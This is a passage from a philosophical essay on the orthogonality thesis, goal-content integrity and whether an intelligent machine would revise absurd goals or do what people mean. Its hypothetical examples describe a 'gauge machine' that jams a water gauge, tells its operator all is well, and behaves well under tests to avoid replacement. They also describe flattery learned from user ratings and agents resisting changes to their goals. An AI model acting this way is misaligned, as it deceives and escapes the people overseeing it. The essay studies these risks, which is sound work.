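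Häggström also rejects the distinction between two kinds of intelligence. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he suggests treating all intelligence as instrumental. He may be right, since even the ability to question one's goals could serve a goal, such as living well. But it doesn't follow that every ability can exist in an agent with any goal whatsoever, which the orthogonality thesis requires.

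### Which standard does the agent use?

Häggström goes through the four ways of defending the orthogonality thesis that Müller and Cannon reject:

- **The machine cannot reflect on its goals.** He rules this out by the definition of superintelligence.
- **It can reflect but does not.** It would constantly reflect on its instrumental goals. He is unsure how often it would reflect on its final goal. Humans seem to do this more than other animals do, which might suggest that a superintelligence would do it even more, but the answer may depend on the machine's design.
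- **It reflects but does not revise.** He thinks this is what would normally happen.
- **It revises but does not act on the new goal.** He rules this out too, because by an AI's goal he means whatever it acts to achieve. On this definition, a machine that judged paperclips worthless and went on making them would not have revised its goal at all.

His reason for expecting no revision is what Bostrom called goal-content integrity, an agent's instrumental reason to keep its present final goals from being changed. Suppose that something prompts a paperclip maximiser to consider caring about ecosystems instead. The reasoning goes as follows:

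1. To decide whether the new goal is better, the machine needs a standard for comparing goals.
2. It is still only considering the change, so what it wants is still paperclips.
3. It therefore asks which choice would lead to more paperclips.
4. If it came to care about ecosystems, it would stop making paperclips, so there would be fewer of them.
5. It keeps its goal.

The argument applies only to final goals, not to the plans that serve them. A machine that finds a better kind of wire will give up its plan to buy the old kind.

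The third step is the important one, because the machine could in principle use a different standard. A participant in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a discussion on LessWrong, distinguished two kinds of agent by what they try to maximise. In slightly simplified notation:

Present standard: E[Σ over t of V₀(s_t)]

Changing standard: E[Σ over t of V_t(s_t)]

- s_t is the state of the world on day t.
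- V₀ is how good that state is according to the goal that the agent has today.
- V_t is how good it is according to the goal that the agent will have on day t.
- Σ adds up the days, and E is the expected value, since the agent can't be sure what will happen.

Suppose the machine has ten days left and makes 100 paperclips a day, each worth one point to it. After the first day, it can keep its goal or adopt one of two others. If it cared about forests instead, it could protect enough trees to earn five points a day under that goal. If it wanted only to sit still, it would earn 1,000 points a day under that goal by doing nothing.

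| Goal from day two | Present standard | Changing standard |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 10 × 100 = 1,000 |
| Forests | 100 + 0 = 100 | 100 + 9 × 5 = 145 |
| Sitting still | 100 + 0 = 100 | 100 + 9 × 1,000 = 9,100 |

The machine goes on making paperclips if it uses the present standard, and gives them up under the changing standard only because sitting still is so easy. Neither standard gives it a reason to choose the forests. To choose them because they are more worthwhile, it would need a standard of worth that was independent of its present and later goals and that affected what it did.

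Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved results of this kind for simplified agents in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). The paper describes three types of agent that can modify themselves. Each has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how much the agent wants it. "Realistic" agents judge the future by their present utility function and foresee that changing it would change their behaviour, so they resist modification. "Hedonistic" agents judge each future moment by whatever utility function they will have then, so they modify themselves. "Ignorant" agents also use their present utility function but overlook the possibility that it might change, so they have no reason to guard against modification.

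*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains a similar proof that an agent will not choose to change its utility function if it judges the change by its present one. The proof assumes that the agent modifies itself only if it expects a definite improvement, so it does nothing when changing and not changing are equally good. These results support goal-content integrity for agents that foresee the effects of a change and judge them by their present goals. They don't establish whether a real machine would be such an agent.

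The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maximiser couldn't look beyond its narrow goal and see that, by some more fundamental measure, ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, it had never been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that an agent can have a stable goal of the kind in dispute. The answer also makes it impossible to test the claim that paperclip maximisers keep their goals, because any machine that changed its goal would be said never to have been one. We still wouldn't know whether a machine that had made nothing but paperclips for ten years was a paperclip maximiser or might yet change its goal.

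### When changing the goal serves the goal

Even an agent that judges everything by its present goal will sometimes serve that goal best by giving it up. Häggström imagines that a far more powerful AI, which wants to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps the paperclip maximiser. The captor can read the maximiser's goal directly from its code, so pretending would not work. If the maximiser refuses to adopt the captor's goal, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise.

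Refuse: 0 paperclips

Change goal: 10^17 paperclips

The prisoner changes its goal because it will get the most paperclips if it stops wanting them, not because it has learned that ecosystems are valuable.

The answer would be different if the prisoner doubted the threat. If it saw a 1% chance that the captor would let it go after a refusal, and could then make 10^20 paperclips, refusing would be worth 0.01 × 10^20 = 10^18 paperclips on average, ten times the heap. The answer also depends on how the agent makes decisions. Häggström notes that the prisoner should give in under both classical approaches, causal and evidential decision theory. It seems that it should refuse under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach designed partly to protect agents from blackmail.

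Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals:

- **Social signalling.** Others may refuse to deal with an agent that they don't trust. If they can inspect its goals, it may benefit from really coming to value keeping its promises.
- **Social preferences.** Others may care what goals the agent has, and it may want to please or frustrate them. The kidnapping is an extreme case.
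- **Preferences about its own goals.** An agent might have the final goal of becoming the kind of agent that is motivated by compassion.
- **Storage costs.** If part of a goal is expensive to store or process and will hardly ever affect a decision, the agent may delete it.

Only an agent with preferences about its own goals comes close to what people imagine when they say a superintelligence would recognise that its goal is absurd. An agent that wanted worthwhile goals would have a reason to examine the goal of making paperclips and to drop that goal if it seemed worthless. But it would have to want worthwhile goals already. In the other cases, the agent could just as easily replace a sensible goal with an absurd one. If the kidnapper had wanted paperclips and the prisoner had wanted to protect ecosystems, the same calculation would have led the prisoner to give up protecting them and maximise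 paperclips instead.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow describes a case with only one agent, Sia. She wants only to press the left-hand button as many times as possible. Pressing it makes her want only to press the right-hand button, and pressing that one makes her want only to press the left-hand button again. The best way for her to press the left-hand button as many times as possible is therefore to keep changing her goal.

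Gallow also asks how common such cases are. He supposes that Sia's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and works out which options she would probably choose if she were ideally rational. He finds a bias towards preserving her desires, but only in the sense that she is more likely to choose an option that preserves them than she would be if she chose at random. As he says of instrumental goals in general, something can be useful without being worth the effort of getting it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one. Similarly, an agent might not protect its goal if doing so used up too much of the steel it needed for paperclips.

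### Ability and motive

Dung (2024) argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that Müller and Cannon misread the orthogonality thesis as denying any connection between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. On Dung's reading, the thesis allows a superintelligence to be better than anyone at moral reasoning and to write excellent ethics papers. But if its only final goal were to make paperclips, it would have no motive to do what those papers recommended, and normally no motive to change that goal.

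This answers Müller and Cannon's objection more directly than Häggström's claim that all intelligence is instrumental. Even if we grant that the machine has general intelligence, including the ability to reason freely about whether paperclips are worth making, they still have to explain why its conclusion would affect its goals.

Müller and Cannon consider the possibility that a machine might see what is right and not be motivated to do it. They treat this as an extra assumption that defenders of the argument would have to justify, and say that anyone who adds it no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. On Dung's reading, this assumption is close to what the thesis says. Müller and Cannon are right that it needs defending, since some philosophers think nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without being moved to do it.

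They also consider a more drastic defence, that no goal is better than any other and so reflection on goals is impossible. They object that people who take this view can call human extinction a risk only by their own standards, and cannot even discuss whether those standards are better than anyone else's. Häggström calls this a straw man. He doubts that there are objective moral truths, but says he still argues about ethics almost daily. The defence is also unnecessary, because a machine could reflect on its goal at length and keep it.

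Dung has more trouble explaining why people revise their final goals if a machine would not. One of his suggestions is that human final goals are basic drives, like those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. On this view, the machine's desire for paperclips might be like our hunger. But a hunger striker feels hungry and still refuses to eat, because other things matter more to her. If the desire for paperclips were like that, something else in the machine might overrule it. Dung can reply that this machine has no other final goals, but then it is too unlike a human being for the comparison to help.

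Dung also suggests that humans and AI systems may differ. He argues that in many present AI systems, the process that sets the final goal is independent of the system's intelligence, and that this may not be true of people. This is a better reply, though whether it holds depends on how developers build the system. Dung claims only that a superintelligence might have no motive to revise its goal, which is enough to defend the orthogonality thesis.

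### Is it a mistake to abandon a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, challenge goal-content integrity. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The argument for goal-content integrity relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not violate means-rationality, because it never fails to take the required means to a goal while it has that goal.

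In a LessWrong discussion of the paper that included Southan, a critic illustrates the argument with a woman called Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest overnight and never finish. She paints all day without pressing it. On the second day she no longer wants the wall to be blue, so she leaves it half painted. According to Southan and colleagues, she is at no point irrational.

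The critic thinks Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one unless she presses it. Southan and colleagues reply that means-rationality allows people to set themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have when the failure happens. The critic answers that Marian is irrational because she doesn't take a step she knows is necessary for something she wants now, not because she fails to finish the wall.

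Who is right depends on the sort of goal. Some goals matter to people only while they have them. Someone who plans to have cake at a party tomorrow loses nothing if she stops wanting it tonight. Other goals are about how the world turns out, even if the person later stops caring. A father who wants his daughter to be safe will refuse a pill that would make him stop caring about her, even though he wouldn't mind afterwards. Southan said in the LessWrong discussion that an agent could pursue something for its own sake without caring about it in the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. That seems possible. But the paperclip maximiser in the usual story wants there to be as many paperclips as possible, including those that will exist after it has changed its mind, so its goal is like the father's.

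Even if Southan and colleagues are right, their argument does not show that an intelligent machine would give up an absurd goal. Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and says the argument does not predict what agents will do. The argument also applies to good goals, so an agent could give up kindness, as well as making paperclips, without being irrational.

### Agents with several goals, or unclear ones

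Häggström's machine has one final goal and knows exactly what it is, and the agents in the mathematical results have exact utility functions. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion, who defended goal-content integrity, said that very few people expect AI to work like this. He expected a goal to emerge from the workings of a complex system without anyone writing it down.

Human goals also differ from the machine's. Bostrom suggests that people are often happy to let their final goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are. People also change their goals on purpose. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. They may already have wanted to become a person who loves someone in that way, or they may have wanted to experience being a parent, which brought the change of goals with it. People whose goals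 conflict may also change some of them to make the whole set more consistent.

Häggström regards this flexibility as a sign of confusion. He thinks people try out different aims because they don't clearly know what they want, if they have final goals at all. The paperclip maximiser knows what it wants and sticks to it, and he says the nearest human equivalent may be a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. If he is right about people, however, the same should hold for any machine whose goals are as unclear as ours, and it would have to work out what it wanted however intelligent it was.

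Consider a machine with two final goals, making paperclips and keeping people safe. It can fill its orders and stop, or it can seize the city's steel. It gives each plan a score out of ten for each goal:

| Plan | Paperclips | Safety | Total if both count equally | Total if paperclips count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the orders and stop | 2 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Seize the steel | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

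If the machine has a fixed rule for weighing the two goals, it has one combined goal, and the same reason to protect it as the paperclip maximiser has to protect its own. If it has no fixed rule, the argument for goal-content integrity doesn't determine what it should do, because it can't work out from its present goals how many paperclips a human life is worth. The machine has to settle this somehow, and reflection may affect the result.

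Müller and Cannon's view is much more plausible for a machine like this. The person brought up to count sand can see that counting it is absurd because she also cares about other things, such as her friends, her health and not being bored. A machine with a similar mixture of concerns might well conclude the same about paperclips. But having several goals is not enough. A machine that wanted to make paperclips, count sand and calculate digits of pi could spend years working out how to balance them without ever finding a reason to care about people. And the machine in the table might resolve its conflict by caring less about safety.

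Looking for conflicts among its desires, beliefs and intentions won't help an agent revise an absurd goal if there are none to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and who knows that he can do it by pressing a button. When he intends to press it, his desire, belief and intention are consistent, so anyone who thinks he ought not to press it needs a reason other than inconsistency.

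*Emergent Morality in AI Weakens the Orthogonality Thesis*, a forum essay, argues that any agent pursuing a goal needs some way to rank what it values, and that this may limit which minds are possible when an agent has several competing goals. The essay speculates that giving a superintelligence many different moral problems to weigh would slow down any reasoning that led to drastic action. But it accepts that the final goal can remain an axiom the agent never questions, so by its own account it weakens the thesis only to a limited extent.

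A machine with unclear goals might instead gradually make them clear. Each time it settled how much one thing mattered compared with another, it would have less left to reconsider. Once everything was settled, it would have a definite goal and a reason to protect it, whether or not the goal was a good one. Its early reflections, perhaps from when it was much less intelligent, could then matter more than its later ones.

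Häggström, following a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes the change in an agent's goals as a path through the space of possible goals, and asks where such paths end. If the orthogonality thesis is right, they can end almost anywhere. If there is a single true morality that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey, they all end in the same place. There might instead be a moderate number of stopping points, some good for humanity and some terrible, or a path might never end. If there are several stopping points, designers could give a machine imperfect goals to begin with, but they would have to find out which starting goals lead to good stopping points and choose from those.

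## If a machine understands what people want, will it do that?

Designers could try to give a machine good goals by telling it in plain words what they want. Many people think this would be enough for any machine clever enough to be dangerous. They argue that a machine would have to know a great deal about people to outwit humanity, so it would surely know that a request for paperclips doesn't give it permission to kill anyone. The usual reply is that the machine would know this but might not want what people want.

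### The common-sense objection

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker discusses stories about machines that carry out requests literally. A machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. Another, told to maximise happiness, has learned what happiness is from pictures of smiling faces and fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

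Pinker calls such stories self-refuting because they implausibly assume that people gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and that a machine able to rewire people's brains would make elementary mistakes about what they meant. In his view, working out what a speaker intends and choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals are part of intelligence, so engineers can't forget to install these abilities. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reprints his best-known version of this argument, that a system that pursued one goal and was oblivious to all others would be "artificially stupid".

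The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) makes a similar argument in an essay on mistaken predictions about AI. He quotes an unnamed researcher who says that a machine might invent incredible technologies in order to turn everything into paperclips, although its decisions would be "just plain dumb". Brooks answers that no such program could exist, because a program smart enough to subvert human society would understand the problems it was causing. He accepts that software can have misguided aims in a small way. After he buys an airline ticket to a city, websites show him ads for tickets there. He attributes this to poor design rather than great intelligence.

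In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects that most discussions involve a hypothetical machine that surpasses humans at every cognitive task but lacks common sense. She says that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea that intelligence could work this way.

They are right that a machine able to take over the world would understand ordinary requests. Suppose it needs steel and tells a supplier, "Let me have everything you've got". It has to predict that he will send his steel and not his office furniture. It would be very strange if a machine could predict how people would interpret its requests but had no idea what they meant by theirs.

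### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky and Soares don't dispute any of this. In *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, an online note to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe a "cube maximizer", a machine whose only objective is to make titanium cubes. In their description, it makes no mistakes about the world, can understand itself completely, and correctly compares actions by the number of cubes they lead to. They say many people nevertheless think they are calling it stupid. They liken the machine to someone who drives very well but doesn't want to go anywhere that other people would like to go.

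People on internet forums often summarise this reply as "the genie knows but doesn't care". The slogan is a little misleading, because some of the best-known genie stories are about devices that don't know what their users want. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until the outcome its user has specified comes about. It also avoids any future in which the user presses its Regret Button. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him, which satisfies the specification because he never pressed it.

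The Outcome Pump shows how hard it is to specify a wish completely. It doesn't show what a machine would do if it understood the wish, because the device understands nothing. Another example in the essay illustrates the reply better. If you ask someone to rescue your elderly mother from a burning building, they know exactly what you want, whether they help or pretend not to have heard.

Pinker himself separates knowing from caring when he discusses the fear that clever machines would want to dominate us. He says goals are "extraneous to the intelligence", and that humans want power because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. In a Quillette interview, *There's Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History* (2023), he adds that an intelligent system will pursue whatever goals people program into it. Many of the people he is criticising agree. *Brooks and Searle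 on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, complains that critics confuse the risk from machines making their own decisions with the risk from machines having antisocial feelings like ours. But if intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, it may not bring concern for people either.

Pinker answers that intelligence consists of satisfying several goals, "not just one at all costs". This definition would exclude the simplest paperclip maximiser, but not the machine with many complicated preferences that *If Anyone Builds It* describes in a footnote. That machine can satisfy most of its preferences with the energy of a few stars, and it uses all the other stars it reaches to make cubes, which leaves nothing for us.

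Pinker also concedes in the interview that a single neural network trained to achieve one goal might well have the kind of stupidity he describes, and he says he would prefer systems that represent several goals and constraints explicitly. Nearly all advanced AI is based on neural networks trained to reduce some measure of error. So his argument is partly a recommendation about how to build machines, which can protect people only if developers follow it.

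Mitchell quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell as saying that a catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and humans who can't specify their preferences completely and correctly. Pinker responds in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), a letter published on a biologist's blog, Why Evolution Is True. He accuses Russell of imagining a technology without obvious safeguards and then announcing that it needs them. According to Pinker, nobody would build a machine with the single goal of making paperclips, since even his food processor has a safety guard.

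The food processor example supports Russell's view more than Pinker's. A food processor has a guard because an engineer thought of fitting one, and a more powerful motor would not have produced one. Pinker may be right that engineers will take similar care with AI, but that is a claim about engineers and is compatible with everything Russell says about machines.

### One request and three machines

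Pinker's dam can be used to compare different ways in which a machine might respond to a request. On Thursday the dam's operator tells a machine, "Keep the reservoir below 40 metres this weekend", and goes home. The forecast is for heavy rain. She obviously wants the dam to be safe, and she doesn't want to flood the village downstream. Consider three machines that might receive her request:

- **The literal machine** wants to do what she asked, but it takes her words to be the whole of the request.
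- **The helpful machine** wants to do what she asked and knows what she meant.
- **The gauge machine** also knows what she meant. But its designers trained it by rewarding low readings on the water gauge, and it has come to want low readings for their own sake.

Each machine scores three plans out of ten. The literal and helpful machines choose the plan that best fits their estimate of what the operator wants. The gauge machine can work out the same score, but it chooses the plan that best fits its own goal.

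| Plan | Literal machine: what it thinks she wants | Helpful machine: what it thinks she wants | Gauge machine: what it thinks she wants | Gauge machine: its own goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the gates fully on Saturday | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Let water out slowly from Thursday | 6 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Jam the gauge at 39 metres | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The literal machine opens the gates and floods the village, because the level might rise above 40 metres for an hour or two if it let the water out slowly. The helpful machine lets the water out slowly. The gauge machine understands what the operator wants as well as the helpful machine does, but it jams the gauge.

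Greater intelligence would affect the literal machine and the gauge machine differently. If the literal machine learned more about people, it would realise that the operator cares about the village, and it would behave like the helpful machine. The gauge machine would realise that she will send an engineer if she finds out about the gauge, so it would tell her that all was well. Pinker and Brooks have a good argument that no highly intelligent machine would resemble the literal one, but it doesn't apply to the gauge machine, which needs to understand the operator to fool her.

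Someone might build the gauge machine by accident. Mitchell gives two examples of machines that didn't do what their designers intended. A programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture rewarded it for speed and penalised it for collisions with its front bumper, so it always drove backwards. Another program seemed very good at classifying images but was really using the time it took to open each file, which varied because different kinds of images were stored in different databases. Neither machine understood what its designer wanted, so these examples don't show that a machine with common sense would behave similarly. But designers of more capable machines also have to reward what they can measure. If a machine acquires its goals from those rewards before it understands people, it may already have different goals by the time it understands what its designers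 intended.

Even so, the gauge machine is dangerous only if it looks for new ways to get low readings. The researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that many useful machines might not do this. She imagines a machine built from a huge number of rules for what to do in each situation. It could reliably tidy a house without ever searching for a better way to do it. A dam controller of this kind might have learned to open the gates a little whenever the reading rises. It would never search for alternatives such as jamming the gauge, although it might handle an unprecedented storm badly. Grace expects buyers will often prefer such machines if more single-minded ones tend to cause harm, though she accepts that there are also incentives to build machines that find their own ways to achieve an objective.

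### Would the machine distrust its own goal?

Some critics think the reply fails because the gauge machine knows that its designers made a mistake. If the rain sensor reported 300 metres of rain in an hour, any intelligent machine would conclude that it was broken. The machine also knows that fallible people designed the part that sets its goal, and that this part now recommends something that would horrify all of them. They argue that the machine should conclude that this part is broken too. A machine that ignored such strong evidence of a fault in one place would probably ignore it elsewhere, and would make too many mistakes to outwit anybody.

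However, a machine that has a reason to repair a faulty sensor may have no reason to correct a faulty goal. A broken rain sensor gives the machine false beliefs, which make it worse at achieving almost any goal. An unintended goal is a mistake by the designers' standards, but it need not make any of the machine's beliefs false or any of its plans fail. Suppose a couple pay for their daughter's piano lessons so that she can entertain clients of the family firm, but she falls in love with music and wants nothing to do with the firm. She may understand how her parents' plan went wrong, but this gives her a reason to change only if she cares about what they intended.

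The critics are right about machines whose goal is to do what their designers intended. Such a machine could treat the goal in its code as evidence of what the designers wanted. Suppose the goal in its code is to open the gates, and let *p* be the probability that the designers want this. Opening the gates scores 10 points if they do and −1,000 if they don't. The machine could also phone them first, which loses one point, and open the gates only if they say yes.

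Open at once: 10p − 1,000(1 − p)

Phone first: 9p − 1(1 − p)

If the machine is 95% sure that the code is right, opening the gates at once is worth 9.5 − 50 = −40.5 points on average, and phoning first is worth 8.55 − 0.05 = 8.5. Opening them at once is better only if the machine is more than 99.9% sure, so it will phone first if it has even a slight suspicion that its designers made a mistake.

The gauge machine can estimate *p* just as accurately, but it doesn't use the estimate to choose a plan, because it compares plans by the readings they will produce. The critics are right only if a machine's final goal is to do what its designers want, it remains unsure whether its code correctly expresses what they want, and this uncertainty affects its decisions. Designers may be able to build such a machine, but a machine could be extremely intelligent without this design.

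A machine could also learn what people want by watching them, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. In Scientific American, Russell describes a robot that observes someone's morning routine and learns that people value coffee. He expects difficulties because people are irrational and weak-willed and don't always act on their values. Their values also conflict, and a machine should neither help nor imitate the few people who are evil.

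Mitchell thinks the approach has further to go than its supporters believe. Researchers have used it to teach machines to play video games, and related methods to teach robots to do backflips, but kindness is much more complicated than a backflip. Even truthfulness has exceptions, such as when the truth would put someone in danger. Greater intelligence should help a machine overcome these difficulties in finding out what people want, but only if the machine already has the goal of giving people what they want.

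### Instructions in ordinary language

Much of this dispute dates from a time when people imagined that programmers would write a goal in code and the machine would pursue exactly that goal. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, instead learn to predict words in an enormous amount of text, and developers then train them to follow instructions in ordinary language.

This has made the literal machine much less plausible. In MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, a shorter version of his essay, Brooks observed that a program might label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" without knowing whether a person can eat a Frisbee or whether a three-month-old can play with one. Language models now answer such questions easily. Mitchell remembers an old computer with a "Do What I Mean" command. If she made a mistake, she could type the command and the computer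 would try to guess what she had intended, which worked surprisingly often. Language models try to guess what the user intended in almost every request.

The change also weakens one explanation of how a gauge machine might arise, namely that it acquired its goal before it understood people. A language model knows a great deal about what people mean by the time developers train it to follow instructions. In principle, the training only has to connect what the model does to that knowledge. This approach seems to work much of the time, since people who ask a language model for a recipe or a summary usually get what they had in mind. In some experiments, though, models know what the user wants and do something else.

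Grace offers another reason for optimism about learned values. Yudkowsky has argued that if designers left a single thing out of a machine's values, such as our dislike of boredom, the future might be almost worthless to us. Grace replies that people make this sort of mistake when they write a list from memory, just as a child drawing a face may forget the nose. Programs that learn from photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose. If a machine learned human values as well as these programs learn faces, it might even act on them better than she does. She adds that small errors may not matter much, because people's values differ too.

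But a program can learn what faces look like without wanting anything, so its success shows only that machines can learn accurately from what they are trained on. Whether a machine acts on what it has learned about human values depends on what its training rewards. Developers commonly reward answers that people rate highly or that pass an automatic test. Helpful answers usually get high ratings, so there is often no conflict between earning the reward and doing what people want. But suppose users tend to give higher ratings to praise, and a woman asks for an honest opinion of her business plan. A model trained on those ratings may tell her that the plan is excellent, even if it can correctly identify the plan as poor and predict that she would rather hear the truth.

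The common-sense objection is stronger for language models than for the machines people imagined earlier, because language models can understand a request well enough for developers to train them to carry it out as intended. But the developers still have to reward the right behaviour, and the model could learn to pursue high ratings instead of what people want.

### Testing a machine before trusting it

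Pinker also argues that a technologically sophisticated society would never "invent and empower" a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips, because engineers develop technology gradually, design it to meet many requirements and test it before they put it to use. He points out that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century.

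Brooks also expects people to have plenty of warning. He says machines that are merely grumpy or annoying will come first, then more belligerent and intelligent ones, and only much later superintelligent ones that want to get rid of us. He expects people to adapt the machines, and the world around them, along the way. He notes that humans lived with horses for thousands of years without a mathematical proof that they were safe, although horses are stronger than we are and have desires of their own.

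This argument is convincing for a machine that takes instructions literally. Such a machine would do badly at even simple errands. If somebody told it to fetch some milk as quickly as possible, it might take the neighbour's. If it were tested on running a dam in a simulated storm, it would flood the simulated village. Nobody would want to buy it or put it in charge of a real dam.

The gauge machine could pass the same tests. On a dry weekend, it can keep the readings low by letting out a little water, as the helpful machine would. In a simulated storm, it lets the water out slowly because it knows the operator is watching and would replace a machine that jammed the gauge. Grace considers a system like this, which understands its situation and pretends to have the goal its developers want until they set it free. She says that if this can happen, a machine's values might be arbitrarily far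 from the ones its developers tried to teach it. Common sense would help such a machine deceive them. Passing the tests therefore shows that a machine knows what people want, but is weaker evidence that it wants the same thing.

How much weaker depends partly on whether the machine can tell when people are testing it. If it can't, it has to behave well all the time or risk being caught. Brooks's argument is relevant here too. Before any machine could hide its goals perfectly, others would probably try and fail, which would alert developers. But the developers might then train the machines until the bad behaviour was no longer visible, and it could be hard to tell whether the training had removed the bad goals or taught the machines to hide them better.

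Pinker's accident statistics also show the limits of learning from experience. As he says, governments and engineers used feedback from those statistics to make technology safer, which means many people had accidents first. This method works when a society can survive its accidents and find out what caused them. It is much less reassuring when a machine behaves well until it has enough power to stop anyone from correcting it.

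People might also give a machine that much power without making a reckless decision. The operator who wouldn't trust an untested machine with a large dam might let it run a small one for a year. If it kept the reservoir at the right level and didn't flood the village, she would have good reason to let it run a larger dam.

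## Can a final goal be irrational?

A machine could know exactly what people want and still fill the world with paperclips, without being wrong about any fact or about how to get paperclips. Many people feel it would still be making a mistake, because paperclips aren't worth what it would destroy to get them. Philosophers were arguing about whether this kind of mistake is possible long before anyone imagined such a machine.

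One complaint about bizarre goals is that it is irrational to have them. A different complaint is that they make no sense as goals, because even the agent who supposedly wants the thing sees nothing good in it. A man who ruins himself to take revenge on a neighbour may be irrational, but anyone can see what he thinks he is getting out of it.

### Desires cannot be false

The view that final goals are beyond rational criticism goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he held that reason works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers what causes what. Neither can motivate someone who doesn't already care about something. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to pay a debt, and learning that one thing causes another will not interest him if he is indifferent to both.

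Hume also argued that a desire, unlike a belief, doesn't represent anything. The belief that it is raining is false if the sky is clear, but a wish for rain can't be false, any more than being thirsty can. He allowed that people call a desire unreasonable when it depends on something that doesn't exist or when the person chooses means that won't work, but he thought the mistake was then in the judgement. Someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious will stop longing for it when he learns that it isn't. Without such an error, Hume held, a desire can't be contrary to reason. He concluded that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched isn't going against reason, and neither is someone who would ruin himself to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness.

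If a machine made paperclips because it believed that people needed them, reasoning could correct that belief, but by Hume's argument it could not correct a desire to make paperclips for their own sake.

Hume also offered an explanation for why some final goals seem irrational to us. Some desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that we hardly feel them, and we mistake them for reason. On this account, when we think we see that paperclips are worthless, we are mistaking our own calm attachment to other things for an insight. The machine isn't overlooking anything, because it doesn't have that attachment.

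Hume's argument about representation shows only that a desire can't be false in the way a belief can. It may have other faults. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) answers that there are reasons for acting as well as for believing, so a desire may be irrational because it provides no reason for acting. A follower of Hume will ask where these reasons come from, if not from what somebody wants. Parfit replies that a person's reason is seldom the desire itself. Someone who helps a stranger usually does it because the stranger needs help, not because she wants to help. He admits that it is controversial whether she would have this reason if she didn't care about the stranger.

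### Ends that reason requires

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that reason not only finds means to our ends but also gives commands that don't depend on what anyone wants. One of them is to treat humanity, in yourself and in other people, always as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he meant roughly the capacity to set ends and act for reasons. He later wrote that everyone ought to have their own perfection and the happiness of others as ends.

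By this standard, the paperclip maximiser acts irrationally when it turns people into wire. It is less clear that Kant would object to making paperclips in itself. A man who makes them in his garage every evening and still helps his neighbours isn't using anyone merely as a means, though Kant might criticise him for neglecting his other talents. Kant objects to having paperclips as one's only goal, which is also what makes the machine dangerous.

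Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary defender of Kant, argues that reason can't govern means unless it also governs ends. Suppose a woman says her goal is to run a marathon, but she never trains. If a person's goal is whatever she wants most at the time, her real goal was to stay on the sofa, and she chose effective means to it. To say that she failed to do what her goal required, we have to treat the marathon as something she has committed to and has reason to pursue. This criticism fits Hume's text quite well. He says that our desires give way without resistance as soon as we see that the means won't work, which doesn't allow for a woman who knows she has to train and doesn't.

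This is a serious problem for anyone who holds that rationality requires people to take the means to their ends but places no requirements on the ends themselves. But the paperclip maximiser can find effective means to its goal without being rationally required to take them, just as a chess program finds strong moves whether or not it has any reason to win.

Korsgaard's more ambitious argument, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), is meant to show that whoever values anything has to value humanity. It runs roughly as follows:

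1. An agent who reflects can't act on a desire until she endorses it as a reason.
2. She endorses it because it fits some conception of who she is, such as a mother or a teacher.
3. She needs such conceptions only because she is human, that is, a being who has to have reasons in order to act.
4. So if she values anything, she must value her own humanity.
5. Reasons are not private, so she must value the humanity of other people too.

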